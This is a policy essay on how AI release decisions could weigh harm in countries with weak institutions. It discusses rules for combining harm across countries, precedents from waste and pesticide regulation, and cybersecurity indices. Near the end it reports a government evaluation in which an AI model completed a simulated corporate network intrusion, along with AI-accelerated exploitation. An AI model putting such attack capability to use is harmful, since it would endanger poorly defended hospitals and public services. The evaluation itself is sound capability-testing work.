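A short position piece that builds on the work of Bernardi and colleagues argues that most of the developing world will lack the institutional capacity to adapt to powerful, poorly secured AI systems by 2030. The countries that build frontier AI may become much more resilient in that time. In the author's view, this would not justify releases that cause severe harm in countries that have not. The piece lists what a society needs before it can adapt, and what many developing countries have only begun to build:

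- national monitoring of how people use AI, and knowledge of the most serious weaknesses
- technical experts in hospitals, transport and emergency services, or access to consultants who can protect these services
- health care, sanitation, vaccination, pandemic plans and supply chains that keep working during a quarantine
- contacts at the leading AI companies whom a government can reach at short notice
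- public bodies with skilled staff, good information and clear responsibility for each kind of harm

Few of these are purely technical. They depend on trust, personal networks and public administration, which money alone cannot quickly create. The piece adds that in some countries armed conflict gives more people a reason to misuse a model, and that a power grid stays down longer after an attack where there are few electrical engineers.

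The piece offers no measurements and describes these beliefs as tentative, but several World Bank publications are consistent with them. *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that regulators in low-income countries cite inadequate budgets as an obstacle much more often than regulators in high-income countries do. *Trust by Design* (2026) warns that governments are introducing digital services and AI systems quickly without adequate cybersecurity or data governance, so their exposure may be growing faster than their defences. *Beyond just IT* reports that cyber incidents in emerging markets affect public administration far more than any other sector, which means the bodies that would have to organise a response are often victims themselves.

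The author rejects three versions of the argument that poorer countries do not have to invent their own defences. Some defences may be easy to introduce, as when most of the world's airports copied new security procedures after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the author cannot think of any that would be enough against catastrophic misuse. Others may be hard to invent but easy to copy, such as a reliable way of watermarking AI-generated content, but the author expects most defences to need complex infrastructure. Finally, governments could buy protection from foreign companies. The author accepts that this might reduce the risk, but objects that poorer countries would be paying companies in rich countries to protect them from risks that rich countries had managed badly.

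The objection to buying defences is that it makes a country politically dependent, which a government facing an attack next month might reasonably accept. The objection to copying them is more convincing, because even a free defence has to be installed before it protects anyone.

The author also raises a doubt about the argument. In some places, so few people may have the technical skill to misuse a model that there would be almost no misuse, even though those places are very vulnerable to a cyber attack. But a lack of local skill offers little protection against online fraud and computer intrusion, because attackers can live far from their victims. It may protect more against crimes that require someone to be present, such as growing a pathogen in a local laboratory. More capable models also reduce the skill that an attacker needs.

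The piece recognises that "the developing world" is too broad a category. Its author expects some of these defences to work in India but is much more sceptical about the Democratic Republic of Congo. A reviewer would have to assess countries individually and then combine the results.

### Four rules for combining harm across countries

Suppose a developer has three equally useful models and will release one of them. The first is good at writing fraudulent messages, which do the most damage where people bank online. The second is good at attacking old, unpatched software, which is most common where public bodies are poor. The third helps ransomware gangs everywhere. The reviewer has estimated the harm each model would add in three countries, using something like the harm formula. Country A has 100 million people and strong institutions, B has 50 million people and moderate ones, and C has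 10 million people and weak ones. All the figures are invented.

| | Fraud model | Old-software model | Ransomware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in A | $900 million ($9 per head) | $100 million ($1 per head) | $500 million ($5 per head) |
| Harm in B | $50 million ($1 per head) | $100 million ($2 per head) | $250 million ($5 per head) |
| Harm in C | $20 million ($2 per head) | $120 million ($12 per head) | $50 million ($5 per head) |
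| Total harm | $970 million | $320 million | $800 million |
| Average of the three per-head figures | $4 | $5 | $5 |
| Highest per-head figure | $9 | $12 | $5 |

A reviewer who minimizes *total expected harm* adds up the losses across countries and chooses the old-software model, whose expected losses total $320 million. This method gives a dollar of loss the same weight in every country. But C, the country least able to cope, bears more than a third of the loss with a sixteenth of the population.

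Measuring harm per head changes the ranking only if the reviewer calculates the loss per head in each country and then averages the three results. Dividing each total by the combined population of 160 million would leave the order the same. With the averaging method, the fraud model comes out best, with an average loss of $4 per head. But a dollar lost in C then counts ten times as much as a dollar lost in A, because C has a tenth of the people. The result could also change if C split into two countries, even if nobody gained or lost anything.

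A reviewer who judges by *harm to the worst-off society* looks only at the country that loses most per head and chooses the model that makes that loss smallest. This is the ransomware model, with a highest loss of $5 per head. With the fraud model, the worst-off society is A, which has good defences but a great deal to steal, so the country that loses most per head is not always the one with the weakest institutions. The reviewer would choose the ransomware model over the old-software model because it lowers the highest loss per head from $12 to $5, even though it causes $480 million more harm.

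Under a *veto for the weakest*, the developer may not release a model that costs the country with the weakest institutions more than a fixed amount. A limit of $1 per head would block all three models, because each costs C more than that. Unlike the first three rules, which compare the available options, a veto can rule out all of them, however large the benefits elsewhere.

"Taking weak institutions into account" could mean any of these four rules, and each leads to a different decision. The total is the best starting point because it counts each person's loss once. But the total alone would let a developer release a model that does most of its damage in one small country, especially if the reviewer counts losses in dollars without considering how much poorer the victims are. A reasonable practice would be to publish the total alongside the loss per head in the hardest-hit country, and to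 require a specific justification when the loss per head is high. This would give a weak country's losses some weight of their own without letting them decide every case.

Reviewers would face the same question within countries. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, deliberately sets aside how costs and benefits are distributed within a nation, but notes that one group may receive the benefits while another bears the costs. The average harm across a country can look tolerable even if most of the victims live in one province with no working hospital.

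### Protecting victims and stopping offenders

So far the table treats each country's institutions as protection for its own residents. Institutions also stop people on their territory from harming others. Hospitals, emergency services and the engineers who maintain networks mostly protect residents. Police, prosecutors and courts help local victims and also arrest offenders whose victims may live anywhere. A laboratory inspector who prevents the theft of a pathogen protects the neighbourhood and everyone the pathogen could later reach.

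Weak policing in one country therefore adds to the number of attempts in others. Suppose that gangs in country C cause a third of A's $900 million loss from the fraud model, or $300 million. If C's police shut down half of this activity and the gangs did not move elsewhere, A would save $150 million. That is more than seven times the $20 million that C itself loses. A reviewer who looked only at the harm within C would give its police very little weight, although they matter more to A's pensioners than many of A's own institutions do. (Finding out where offenders actually operate is difficult and needs measures of its own.)

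Two attacks in 2017 show how far harm can spread. Both used worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. WannaCry, a ransomware worm, began to spread on 12 May, and within two days Europol was reporting about 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The National Audit Office found that the worm disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts.

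NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. It spread through the internal networks of multinational firms and destroyed data far outside Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its loss at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Both figures are rough, because many victims never published their losses.

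A weakness at one software supplier in Ukraine thus became expensive for a shipping company in Copenhagen. Rich countries had weak points too. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had released a patch against the worm's method of spreading, but English hospitals had not installed it everywhere. Both worms also used a break-in method that, by most accounts, the United States National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. An anonymous group published it in April 2017, and like released model weights, it could not then be recalled.

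These attacks also don't show that ordinary police work would have prevented the harm. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. A state behind such an attack is unwilling to stop it, so a higher score for its police would not help. The same problem can arise inside a country. *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* argues that people will first use AI to seize power in countries that use frontier models without building them. If the offenders control the government, stronger security services could increase the harm. A reviewer therefore has to know what a country's institutions are likely to do as well as what they can do.

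### The case for counting weak institutions

The simplest argument for counting weak institutions is that a release decision should reflect its consequences, which depend partly on institutions. A reviewer who assumes American or European defences everywhere will probably misjudge the risk in Malawi or Bolivia. But benefits are consequences too, so the argument supports including weak institutions in the estimate without giving them priority over everything else.

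A second argument concerns consent. A company in California publishes a model, its shareholders and customers gain, and a clinic in another country has to deal with an attack that would otherwise have failed. Nobody asked the clinic or its government. People generally accept that someone who imposes a serious risk on others for profit owes them more than a favourable balance of benefits and harms. The best reply is that consent cannot be a strict condition for releasing a technology. Nobody asked the whole world before publishing encryption software or connecting a new country to the internet, and people who would go without a useful model have not consented to that either. The argument still supports a duty to consult the people at risk, to reduce the harm where this is easy, and perhaps to help pay for defences. The position piece similarly asks whether developers could commit to building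 resilience where they deploy their models.

Governments of countries that build frontier AI may also have a conflict of interest. Jackson argues that resilience to AI risk can be a national advantage, because a country that loses less to accidents and misuse keeps more of the benefits, and that this advantage grows as AI incidents become more severe and spread more easily. If so, a release that harms every country may still improve the relative position of the most resilient ones, which are likely to include the countries that build frontier AI. Their governments would then have less reason to object to a harmful release than the governments of countries that could not recover from it. This is an inference from Jackson's argument, which is about how nations compete. It is still a reason not to leave the estimate entirely to the developer and its home government.

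### Objections to a rule based on the weakest country

Some country will always have the weakest institutions. If its weakness is enough to block a release, the developer may never be able to publish a capable model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, make a related argument about government restrictions on AI companies. They believe that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction gains a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to capable models. They challenge supporters of such restrictions to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

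A developer can partly answer this objection by replacing the veto with a delay that has a purpose and an end date, such as the time needed to patch a particular kind of hospital equipment. If nobody has done the work by that date, the developer has to decide again on the evidence at that time. A delay of a few months will not fix a country's whole civil service, so when that is the problem, the developer has to justify the delay by what it achieves elsewhere.

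A company or foreign government that withholds a model from poorer countries "for their own good" is paternalistic, because it makes their decisions for them. The foreword to the World Bank's report says developing countries should leave it to the rich world to worry about whether AI will doom humanity, and concentrate on not missing another technological revolution. Iradukunda and Cass-Beggs disagree in their paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. With views this divided, outsiders cannot assume that people in poorer countries want either more caution or less.

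A developer could ask each government whether it wants the model released. A government that understands the risk and still wants the model has a strong claim to decide for its own residents. Its claim is weaker when its offenders will target people in neighbouring countries, because it cannot accept a risk on behalf of those people. Asking is also of limited use with open weights, because the developer has to make one decision for every country, even if 120 governments say yes and 70 say no.

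**Lost benefits.** Delaying a model's release also harms people, though they are harder to identify. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) describes AI as a rare chance for poorer economies whose growth is weak. In Bangladesh, AI-generated medical imaging let clinics screen 40 per cent more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor that works by text message produced nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 per student. The World Bank report estimates that AI could make 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 per cent in rich ones. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that, if AI progress continues and its gains go mainly to American developers, countries without their own frontier AI may permanently lose the ability to compete.

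However, most of the World Bank's examples do not need a frontier model. The report recommends small, cheap tools that can run offline, and says that the first benefits will probably come from products already on the market. Holding back one frontier model for a few months would not affect the tutor in Ghana. An essay on the blog Under Development also doubts that the gains will be so large, arguing that poor countries stand to gain less from AI than rich ones. The World Bank's announcement says that AI could widen the gaps between countries and create new safety risks if governments do nothing about skills, infrastructure and institutions. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* disputes the idea that safety must hinder adoption.

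The objection is still serious when a delay is long or repeated. Delaying a frontier model also delays the cheap models that come from it a year later and the local adaptations that open weights allow. A reviewer should therefore estimate the benefits of the particular release, rather than everything that AI might do for development.

A model that finds weaknesses in software can help the people who have to repair them. A poorly funded hospital cannot hire a security team, so a free tool may be worth more to it than to a bank. Kapoor and Narayanan note that earlier free tools of this kind became a core part of defence. A rule that withholds models because hospitals have weak security could deny those hospitals a tool for improving it.

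Somebody has to run the tool, decide which of its findings are genuine and install the patches without shutting down hospital wards. WannaCry spread among computers for which a patch already existed. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and lack the capacity to protect themselves, and that fixing this will take investment and planning. They also doubt that the American federal government does this kind of work well, and many poorer governments have far fewer resources. Free access to the model helps most where a capable organisation is ready to use it on behalf of others. A developer can sometimes give such organisations access first without publishing the weights, so the need for defensive tools does not always require an immediate release to everyone.

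A company that sells access to a closed model gains when a competitor cannot publish free weights, so it could cite weak institutions abroad without intending to do anything about them. It is reasonable to suspect this motive, but the harm may still be real. The same test therefore has to apply to closed models, since a fraudster can rent access to them, and someone other than a company with a stake in the result should estimate the risk. A developer that delays a release because of weak hospitals should also be able to say what it is doing to help those hospitals in the meantime.

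These objections rule out an unlimited veto, but not the weaker claim that a reviewer should estimate the harm in poorly defended countries and change the timing or form of a release when doing so would prevent a substantial part of that harm.

### Two precedents: hazardous waste and pesticides

International rules already tie trade in some hazards to what the recipient can handle. The Basel Convention is a treaty on moving hazardous waste across borders. Governments adopted it in 1989, after companies from industrialised countries had dumped toxic waste in poorer ones. The current text, in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, contains four relevant rules:

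- The importing state must consent in writing before a shipment leaves.
- The exporting state must not allow a shipment if it has reason to believe that the recipient will not manage the waste in an environmentally sound way.
- The country that produced the waste must require its sound management and cannot pass this obligation on to the importing country.
- Under an amendment in force since December 2019, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union, together with Liechtenstein, may not send hazardous waste to any other country. This ban binds only the states that have accepted it.

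The second rule is very close to the principle that a release should depend on institutional capacity. The ban replaces individual judgement with a fixed list, using membership of a group of mostly rich countries as a proxy for the ability to handle waste.

Kellenberg and Levinson explain in *Waste of Effort?* (2013) that if every country regulated waste properly, trade in it would be like any other trade, and a country with good facilities could profit from treating other people's waste. But some countries' institutions cannot give their citizens the protection they want. For those countries, better regulation would be preferable, but limiting imports may be the best available policy.

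To test whether the Basel Convention worked, Kellenberg and Levinson compared shipments of 60 types of waste among 124 countries between 1988 and 2008, before and after the countries joined. Countries that ratified the convention did export less, but they would apparently have done so anyway. Rich countries that accepted the ban on exports to poorer ones did not measurably reduce those exports as a result. Only one limited effect survived all the checks: poorer countries that accepted the ban imported less of the most toxic waste from rich ones. The trade categories mix hazardous with harmless waste, and the data end eleven years before the ban took legal force, so the study cannot show how the ban works today.

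Yang's later *Trade for the Environment* (2020) concludes that the restrictions neither curbed the waste trade nor protected vulnerable countries from dumping. The least developed countries oppose the trade but remain the most exposed to illegal dumping, because they have little technology and weak oversight. Yang also reports that when China, the largest importer of recyclable waste, banned 24 kinds of solid waste in 2017, dealers looked for other destinations, and Thailand, India, Malaysia and others soon introduced their own restrictions. Yang recommends replacing the division into rich and poor with a finer classification of countries, and helping the vulnerable ones build the capacity to regulate waste. Campaigners value the export ban more highly. When it took effect, the NGO Shipbreaking Platform welcomed it as a landmark of environmental justice in *Global ban on exporting hazardous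 waste to developing countries becomes law* (2019), but noted that exports of electronic waste, plastic and old ships continued.

The pesticide code is a closer comparison in one respect, because pesticides, like AI models, are useful to the people who receive them. The Food and Agriculture Organization introduced the code in 1985 and now issues it jointly with the World Health Organization. Under the code, governments and companies should avoid pesticides that require uncomfortable, expensive or hard-to-obtain protective equipment, especially where the users are small farmers in hot climates. A government may also consider banning a highly hazardous product if no other measure would make it safe enough to handle. The test is therefore whether the product is safe for the people who will actually use it, rather than for a trained worker with full equipment.

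The code is voluntary, and four decades after its introduction pesticide poisoning is still common among farm workers in poorer countries. It is hard to say how much worse the problem would be without the code. The clearest success came from Sri Lanka's national regulator, which banned one group of highly toxic pesticides after another. The country's suicide rate fell by about 70 per cent between 1995 and 2015, mainly because fewer people died of poisoning, though other changes in the country may have contributed. But the regulator could choose which products to remove and leave farmers with less dangerous ones.

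A government has no comparable control over an open-weight model. Waste arrives on a ship with papers and a named recipient, and pesticides pass through importers and shops, so officials can intervene. Model weights arrive by download and may endanger people who never received them. Action by the recipient country's own authorities, which has the best record in these two cases, is therefore mostly unavailable once the weights are public. The developer or its government would have to consider the recipients' capacity before the release. The waste trade suggests that exporters do this poorly when the rule is vague or when a list of rich countries replaces an assessment. A better rule would need evidence about particular defences in particular countries, such as how quickly hospitals install a patch.

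## Measuring a country's cyber defence

To include a country's cyber defence in a risk estimate, a reviewer needs to know what share of attacks its institutions stop and how much of the damage they repair. The best-known country scores are commitment measures, which count the laws, strategies and public bodies that exist on paper, so they do not provide these figures. Performance measures record what institutions achieve, such as how quickly they patch vulnerable software, but each covers only a small part of a country's defences.

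### The Global Cybersecurity Index

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has scored countries on cybersecurity since 2015. The fifth edition, ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers 193 member states and the State of Palestine. A country can earn up to 20 points in each of five areas, which ITU calls pillars:

- *Legal:* laws on computer crime, data protection, the reporting of data breaches and the security of critical infrastructure
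- *Technical:* teams that respond to computer incidents, and frameworks for adopting security standards
- *Organisational:* a national strategy and an agency responsible for carrying it out
- *Capacity development:* awareness campaigns, training, school and university courses, and support for the security industry
- *Cooperation:* agreements with other countries, between agencies and with private firms

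Each government names a focal point, usually an official, who collects information from other bodies and completes a questionnaire of 83 questions, all but one of which count towards the score. The focal point answers "yes", "partial or in progress" or "no", and has to support the answers with evidence such as a document, a photograph or a web link. ITU staff check that the evidence is relevant, and the focal point can then correct or approve the result.

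According to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), 172 countries named a focal point and 152 returned the questionnaire. For the other 42, ITU staff searched public sources and sent their draft to the government for comment. If the government did not reply, the staff scored the draft as it stood. A question without evidence gets zero, so a country can lose points because its government is slow to reply or publishes little online.

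One question in the technical pillar concerns whether the country has a national computer incident response team, a group that coordinates the response when attackers break into important systems. Suppose the focal point answers yes and sends a link to the team's website. If ITU staff accept the link, the answer scores 1. A team still in preparation scores 0.5, and no team scores 0. A second or third document does not raise the score. ITU then multiplies each answer q in the pillar by a weight w and adds up the results:

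**pillar score = 20 × (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ)**

The weights in a pillar add up to 1. If the question about the team had a weight of 0.1 (an invented figure), a country would earn two points out of 100 for an existing team and one for a planned team. Two points would move a country with 54 points up a tier. The questionnaire also covers some of the team's activities, such as running exercises, so an active team can earn more. But a team of three working office hours would score the same on the main question as a team of 200 working around the clock.

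To set the weights, ITU asked 140 experts to divide a fixed budget of points among the questions in their field, and averaged the results. About 90 per cent of the experts worked for governments or regulators. ITU did not show countries the weights while it was collecting answers, which made it harder for them to target the questions with the most weight. ITU adds the pillar scores together, so a country can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. A country with full marks in four pillars and none in the technical pillar would score 80.

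The ITU used to rank countries, but its member states asked it to stop. It now sorts them into five tiers, partly because differences between neighbouring scores were often smaller than the likely error.

| Tier | ITU's name for it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-modelling | 95 to 100 |
| 2 | Advancing | 85 to under 95 |
| 3 | Establishing | 55 to under 85 |
| 4 | Evolving | 20 to under 55 |
| 5 | Building | under 20 |

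Tier 1 contains 46 countries, up from the 30 it would have contained in the previous edition under the same boundaries. ITU expects the top tier to become less informative as more countries reach it. This is a drawback for estimates of harm, which need the most precise figures for the best-defended countries.

ITU explains in the report that the index "does not measure the quality of actions", only whether they are in place, partly in place or absent. In its list of frequently asked questions, ITU gives "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an example of an incorrect statement. A high score means that a country has taken more of the measures on ITU's list. ITU keeps the submitted evidence confidential, so outside researchers cannot check individual answers.

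ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) sets out a plan to collect governments' answers from August to December 2026, finish checking them by June 2027 and publish the report in late 2027. Until then, reviewers have to use answers from 2023 and 2024, which predate the AI models whose release they are considering. ITU intends to publish the average weights this time, so outsiders will be able to see how much each question contributes.

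### Public evidence and reviews inside the country

The National Cyber Security Index, run by an Estonian foundation called the e-Governance Academy, accepts only public evidence, such as laws, official documents and government websites. It publishes links to this evidence so that readers can check the scores. The index also compares a country's security score with its level of digital development, which roughly indicates whether its defences are keeping pace with its exposure.

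The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford developed the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model. Reviewers spend several days in a country at its government's invitation, holding group discussions with officials, police, companies, universities and civil society. They also study documents, then rate many aspects of the country's cybersecurity at one of five stages of maturity, from "start-up" to "dynamic". The discussions can reveal that no prosecutors are trained to apply a law, or that hospital managers have never heard of the national response team. These problems would not show up in a questionnaire that covered only whether the law and the team exist.

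| | Who supplies the information | Can outsiders check it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Cybersecurity Index | Government focal points, with checks and desk research by ITU | No, the evidence is confidential | How well the measures work |
| National Cyber Security Index | Contributors and the index's own staff, from public sources | Yes | Work that governments do not publish, and how well published measures work |
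| Capacity Maturity Model | People in the country who meet the reviewers, and documents | Partly, if the government agrees to publish the report | Countries that do not invite a review, and problems that participants do not mention |

The Oxford reviews are the most useful of the three for understanding a single country. They are less useful for comparing countries, because they take place in different years and their findings depend on who attends the discussions. The reviewers also do not test any systems, so they rely on the accounts, however frank, of the people who run the country's defences.

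### Institutions that exist mainly on paper

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why government reforms fail, describe a pattern they call isomorphic mimicry. A government can copy the laws, agencies and organisation charts of effective states, and receive approval and money for doing so, even though the new bodies cannot do the job. The term comes from biology, where a harmless snake can gain protection by looking like a venomous one. The officials need not be dishonest, because a ministry under pressure to show results within a year has time to pass a law and open an office but not to train a generation of investigators.

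They also warn against giving a new organisation more work than it can manage. A response team with five employees might learn to handle incidents at a few ministries. If the government immediately makes it responsible for every hospital, bank and power station, it may fail at all of them.

Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett compared the time a business should legally need to obtain a permit with the time firms reported. The legal requirements were a poor guide to what firms experienced, particularly where strict rules were weakly enforced. Cybersecurity may have a similar gap between rules and practice. ITU found that 110 countries had a framework for adopting security standards, but in technical scans, between 14 and 35 per cent of mail services, depending on the region, used weak encryption or none.

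A score can also encourage governments to copy the form of effective institutions without making them work. ITU advises countries that they can raise their score by adopting the measures on its list, but urges them to look beyond the score and make those measures effective. The average score has risen by 27 per cent since 2020. Much of this may be real progress, and the questions also changed between editions, but governments could produce the same rise by creating many new bodies that achieved little.

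These measures still have some value, however, because a government cannot improve an incident response team that it has not set up. A negative answer is often more informative than a positive one. ITU lists 55 countries with no national team in place or in progress. Unless ITU has missed a team, a hospital in one of those countries has no national team to call during an attack. In the other 139 countries, a reviewer still has to find out whether anyone would respond to the call.

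### Patching speed, exposed systems and recovery time

Patching speed is the most direct of the common performance measures. When a software company publishes a fix, researchers can measure how long half of the vulnerable systems take to install it. They get the data from security software on users' machines or from internet scans, in which a program contacts millions of addresses and examines the replies.

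After Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, was discovered in 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues used such scans to find servers that were still vulnerable. They warned a randomly chosen half of the operators first. Over the following days, the warned operators patched at a rate almost 50 per cent higher than the others. This is good evidence that such warnings, a simple service that a national response team could provide, speed up patching.

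Scans can also count exposed systems, such as computers that accept remote logins from anywhere or run software that no longer receives updates. ITU's report includes scan data from the company Dreamlab Technologies on DNSSEC, a protection that lets a computer check that it has the correct address for a website. Only 0.43 per cent of providers in Africa had adopted it, compared with 1.52 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, 11.28 per cent in Europe and 13.13 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The last group's higher rate does not mean that it is the best protected against computer crime, because DNSSEC does nothing against a criminal who logs in with a stolen password. A reviewer therefore has to choose indicators that match the kind of misuse.

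Scans also miss systems that are not connected directly to the internet, such as the internal hospital networks where ransomware often does most of its damage. If a ministry's website runs in a data centre abroad, the scan counts it for the wrong country. A small number of exposed systems does not necessarily mean good security, since a country with few computers will also have few exposed ones. The count should therefore be divided by the number of internet subscribers, or by the number of all servers the scan found.

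Recovery time is how long it takes to restore an essential service after a disruption begins. It is directly relevant to the share of loss repaired, but victims seldom publish it. Central banks are an exception. Central Banking's *Payments 2026* (2026), a set of benchmarks from a trade publication, covers unplanned outages and average downtime in the systems that settle large payments between banks. It reports that the number of unplanned outages had doubled, and that the central banks with the longest downtime typically planned to upgrade their systems within a year. These outages include technical faults as well as attacks. Repairing a failed update tests some of the staff and backup systems needed after an attack, but it doesn't test whether the staff can find and remove an intruder.

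### The Conficker clean-up

One study compared countries on a performance measure to test whether a widely recommended institution worked. The study concerned Conficker, a worm that began to spread among Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had just published a patch, but in January a third of all machines still had not installed it. The worm connected infected computers into a botnet, a network that criminals control remotely. Every day the infected computers tried to contact 250 newly generated web domains for instructions.

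A group of companies and researchers registered or blocked these domains and directed the traffic to their own servers, known as sinkholes, which logged each attempt. The criminals soon lost control of the botnet and abandoned it, but six years later nearly a million machines were still infected. With the attackers gone, the decline in infections depended almost entirely on how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers.

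Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014 to test whether infections fell faster in countries with a national anti-botnet programme, such as Germany, Japan and Australia. These programmes typically collect data on infected computers and pass it to internet providers, who warn their customers. A website or call centre then helps them remove the infection.

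The logs listed infected computers by internet address, and a German household's address typically changed every day while a Dutch one could stay the same for months. A weekly count of addresses would therefore have made Germany look much worse than it was. The researchers used hourly counts, which largely avoid this problem, and divided them by the number of broadband subscribers. They excluded India, where many customers shared the same addresses, and Malaysia, where the data had long gaps.

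For each country, they described the rise in infections with one curve and the decline with another. The curve for the decline was

**infections after t weeks = H × e^(−γt)**

where H is the number at the peak and γ is the rate of clean-up. In the median country γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by about 37 per cent a year. They fell by about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 per cent in the fastest.

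Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with national programmes cleaned up faster than the others. If the programmes had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54). Countries differed much more in their peak infection rates, which ranged from 0.01 per cent of broadband subscribers to over 1 per cent. A country's general level of digital development and its use of unlicensed software explained 78 per cent of this variation, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things being equal, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had peaks 5.5 times as high as countries with little. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared the updates would disable the software.

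Such programmes may still help. The test covered only a few of them, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Staff of the German programme told the researchers that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the programme began in 2010. Internet providers may also have ignored warnings about a botnet that nobody controlled any more, although the infected machines remained open to other attacks. The 78 per cent refers to how far the worm spread, whereas the programmes were mainly meant to speed up the clean-up. Finland, where the response team, the regulator and internet providers had worked together on notification since 2005, had consistently low infection rates.

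Even so, commitment indices reward measures such as a national anti-botnet centre, and in this case having one did not help to predict how fast a country removed infections. A reviewer would have learned more from the country's use of automatic updates.

Microsoft examined more than 80 social and economic indicators and used 34 of them, including income per head, literacy and the rule of law, to predict a country's malware rate. iTnews' *Poor countries suffer more from malware* reports that the company also found strong correlations between infection levels and membership of international agreements, such as the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime. This offers some support for commitment measures. But richer countries may be more likely both to join such agreements and to have newer computers, so the correlation does not show that joining reduces infections. The infection rate also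 does not measure the damage infections cause.

*Assessing the Macro-Level Correlates of Malware Infections Using a Routine Activities Framework* associates more technological infrastructure and greater political freedom with more reported infections, which appears to contradict these findings. But it used a public collection of known infections, to which a country with more computers and more people looking for malware will contribute more cases. The Conficker study used the same sinkholes for every country and measured infections relative to the number of subscribers. The way researchers count infections can therefore affect whether digital development appears to protect a country or endanger it.

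None of these results shows how well a country's score on the Global Cybersecurity Index predicts what happens later. The Conficker data end in 2014, before the index's first edition appeared. A proper test would compare the 2024 scores with infections or losses in the following years and check whether the scores improve on a prediction from income and digital development alone. Without such evidence, a reviewer cannot convert a country's tier into a share of attacks stopped.

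### Defence against attackers who use AI

A country's past performance reflects the attackers it has faced, most of whom had limited time and skill. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, completed a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. The attack required 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human professional would need about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6.

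The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had gained access to them, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The defences missing from the simulation are largely the ones that distinguish strong institutions from weak ones. A hospital where nobody monitors the network resembles the simulation fairly closely, so the results are more worrying for countries where such hospitals are common. They do not show how much of a well-defended country's advantage would remain. The institute could investigate this by repeating the attack against a security team that watches for alarms and can disconnect machines.

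**Faster exploitation.** AI could also make patching speed less useful as a measure of cyber defence. Suppose country A patches half of its remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days, and country B every 120 days. If criminals need 90 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, 12.5 per cent of the systems are still vulnerable in A by then and 59 per cent in B. If AI cuts this to five days, the figures are 89 and 97 per cent. A's faster patching still protects it against later attacks, but gives it almost no protection on the fifth day.

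Das and Panda (2026), in *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos*, report a similar concern among security companies in India. The head of one company called a 90-day patching deadline an "open invitation" when a model can produce a working attack within hours. He sells security services, so he has an interest in making the threat sound urgent. But many banks do patch quarterly, and some still run decades-old software that is difficult to change.

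Attackers sometimes exploit a software flaw before a patch is available. In Cyprus Mail's *AI-driven cyber threats put financial stability under pressure*, the governor of Cyprus's central bank cites research by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) showing that in more than 70 per cent of recent cases of exploitation, the software's maker had too little time to fix the flaw beforehand, up from 31 per cent in 2021. These figures cover recorded cases of exploitation, not all cyber attacks, many of which use stolen passwords or, like the WannaCry worm, old flaws. They still suggest that a reviewer should give more weight to how quickly organisations detect intruders, contain damage and restore services. The governor argues for the same priorities.

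In a blog post of May 2026, the IMF warned that AI could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in widely used systems at the same time, causing "correlated failures" that could disrupt payments and confidence in the financial system. National scores are poorly suited to measuring this danger. A country that stops nine out of ten attacks when they arrive separately could still have most of its banks disabled on the same day if they all depend on the same vulnerable program. A reviewer would need to know which software and suppliers a country's critical organisations share, as well as how well each organisation defends itself.

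The country would also need a way to continue without those systems. In December 2026 OMFIF, a think tank on monetary policy, and the security company Giesecke+Devrient published a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70 per cent of them considered a complete 24-hour failure of the main payment systems a critical or significant threat to financial stability, according to Boursorama's *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*. Only 8 per cent expected offline payments to be widely available during such a failure, and the rest were evenly split between expecting none and expecting only limited or private ones. Where offline payments exist, they are often restricted to urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel. The report adds that cash machines and the networks that supply them may be unable to meet a sudden rise in demand.

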